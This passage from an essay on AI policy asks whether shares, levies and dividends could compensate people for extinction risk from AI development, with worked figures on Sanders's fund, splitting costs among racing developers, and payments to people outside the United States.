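Nobody is offering these shares as payment for the chance of extinction. OpenAI presents its stake as a way to share AI's gains. According to Sanders's bill, AI gets its value from humanity's collective knowledge, and a few oligarchs took creative work without permission or compensation. If that is right, the companies already owe people for the work, and paying that debt would not also compensate them for being put in danger.

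A person could still treat a share as payment for danger if she received it on top of anything else the company owed her and could sell it for cash today. But eight billion people couldn't all sell at once, because nobody would be left to buy. People may also sell for too little. Yelizarova writes in *The Missing Institution* that Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union fell. Most people knew little about markets and badly needed cash, so they sold their vouchers to brokers at very low prices, which helped create the oligarchs. Czechoslovakia did better after teaching people what the vouchers were worth, though its economy was also more stable.

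A share that the farmer can't sell would pay nothing after extinction, but he would have no use for the money then. The more serious problem is how much it would have to pay if he survives. If a successful AI made him ten times richer even without the share, an extra dollar would be worth only a hundredth as much to him as it is today, assuming a risk aversion of 2. The share would then have to pay at least $230,000 to do him as much good as $2,300 now. His new wealth might be worth the risk by itself, but in that case the share would add very little.

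The share would be worth much more to him if AI took away his living and made its owners rich, so he would receive the money when he needed it most. Shares are therefore good insurance against losing one's income to AI, the danger most of these proposals address.

A share should therefore count as payment for extinction risk only if its owner can sell it at a fair price while the danger lasts, or would freely choose it over the cash she could ask for. Sanders's fund fails the first test, since Americans couldn't sell their part of it. Each person's part would be worth about $20,600 at his office's valuation, so few people who wanted $100,000 for a 1% risk would choose it over the cash.

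The votes attached to the shares might matter more than the money. A seven-member commission would vote the fund's half of each company and place directors on its board, who could put public safety ahead of profit. If they stopped a dangerous project, people in other countries would be safer as well as Americans. A government stake without a duty to put safety first could make people less safe. Axios points out that if the government owned part of OpenAI, it would have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit the release of OpenAI's models.

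### Dividing the bill among rivals

In a comment on Sammet and Wale's proposal, one reader argued that the first company to build a more powerful model adds most of the risk, and that companies that catch up later add less.

Suppose either of two developers would create a 0.8% risk of extinction by going ahead alone, and both together would create a 1% risk. If each pays for the risk it adds, the first to advance owes Americans $27.2 trillion and the second owes $6.8 trillion. Each would therefore have a reason to wait for the other to go first.

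A race makes this rule hard to apply. Each company can say that the other would have gone ahead anyway, so it added only 0.2 percentage points of risk. If a court accepted both arguments, the companies would together owe $13.6 trillion, leaving $20.4 trillion of the $34 trillion bill unpaid. Splitting the bill equally would cover all of it, but then neither company would gain by waiting for the other to go first. The best rule may be to charge the leader more when there is clear evidence of who moved first, and split the bill equally otherwise. Companies would then have a reason to hide their progress, so regulators would need access to models before release.

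The same reader suggested a levy on models above 30% of the size of the largest existing one. If the largest has a size of 100 and the levy is $1 billion for each unit above the threshold, a company that trains a model of size 200 owes $170 billion. The threshold then rises from 30 to 60, so a rival that trains an equally large model owes $140 billion. The rival pays only 18% less, even if it adds much less danger than the first company did.

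A new tax might also not apply to the leading company at all. Sammet and Wale concede that governments couldn't tax companies retroactively for models they had already trained. The company that did most to start the race would keep its lead while its challengers paid the tax.

The reader thought fewer than five companies had a realistic chance of winning the AI race, and would rather make them get permission from an international body. With so few companies, that seems more practical than calculating how much each should pay. But under a permit system, people wouldn't be paid for whatever danger remained.

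### People outside the paying country

Sanders's fund would pay only people in the United States, who are about 4% of those at risk. If it divided its $350 billion a year equally among everyone on Earth, each person would get $44. At the farmer's lower VSL, that would cover a yearly risk of about 1 in 5,300, which is a larger risk than the 1 in 9,700 covered by the $1,030 Sanders would pay an American. But the American's payment would also fall to $44, which would leave them with almost no compensation.

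A token tax would let other countries collect some money themselves, because Irwin and colleagues propose collecting the tax where people use AI rather than where companies host it. But each country's revenue would depend on how much AI its people use, not on how much danger they face. Suppose Kenyans make up 0.7% of humanity but buy 0.1% of Anthropic's services. Of the $6.8 billion from a 10% tax, Kenya would get $6.8 million, or about 12 cents per person. Dividing the revenue equally among everyone in the world would give Kenya about $48 million.

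Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the Windfall Trust, proposes a global dividend that would start with the poorest communities and expand to others as funding grew. The money might come from shares in AI companies, taxes on AI's gains, or charges on companies that automate large parts of their workforce. The institution that would distribute the dividend doesn't exist yet.

Yelizarova doubts that an earlier plan, the Windfall Clause, would be enough. Under that plan, AI companies would promise to share part of their profits above some threshold, such as 1% of world output. That is about $1 trillion, or 15 times Anthropic's current yearly revenue, so a company might never owe anything. It could also hide its profits, reinvest them or move them elsewhere.

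Her case for a worldwide payment comes closer than the others to payment for risk, because it rests partly on people's "shared exposure to the economic upheaval AI may bring." But she means the risk of losing work and income, not the risk of extinction. A dividend for economic losses could reasonably wait until AI had made its owners rich, while someone who wanted payment for the risk of dying would need it sooner.

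Poor countries have little power to demand payment. Kenya could tax AI services or refuse to let developers sell them there, but a developer that expects to earn most of its money elsewhere could accept the loss and carry on. The farmer would then have neither the services nor the payment and would still be in danger.
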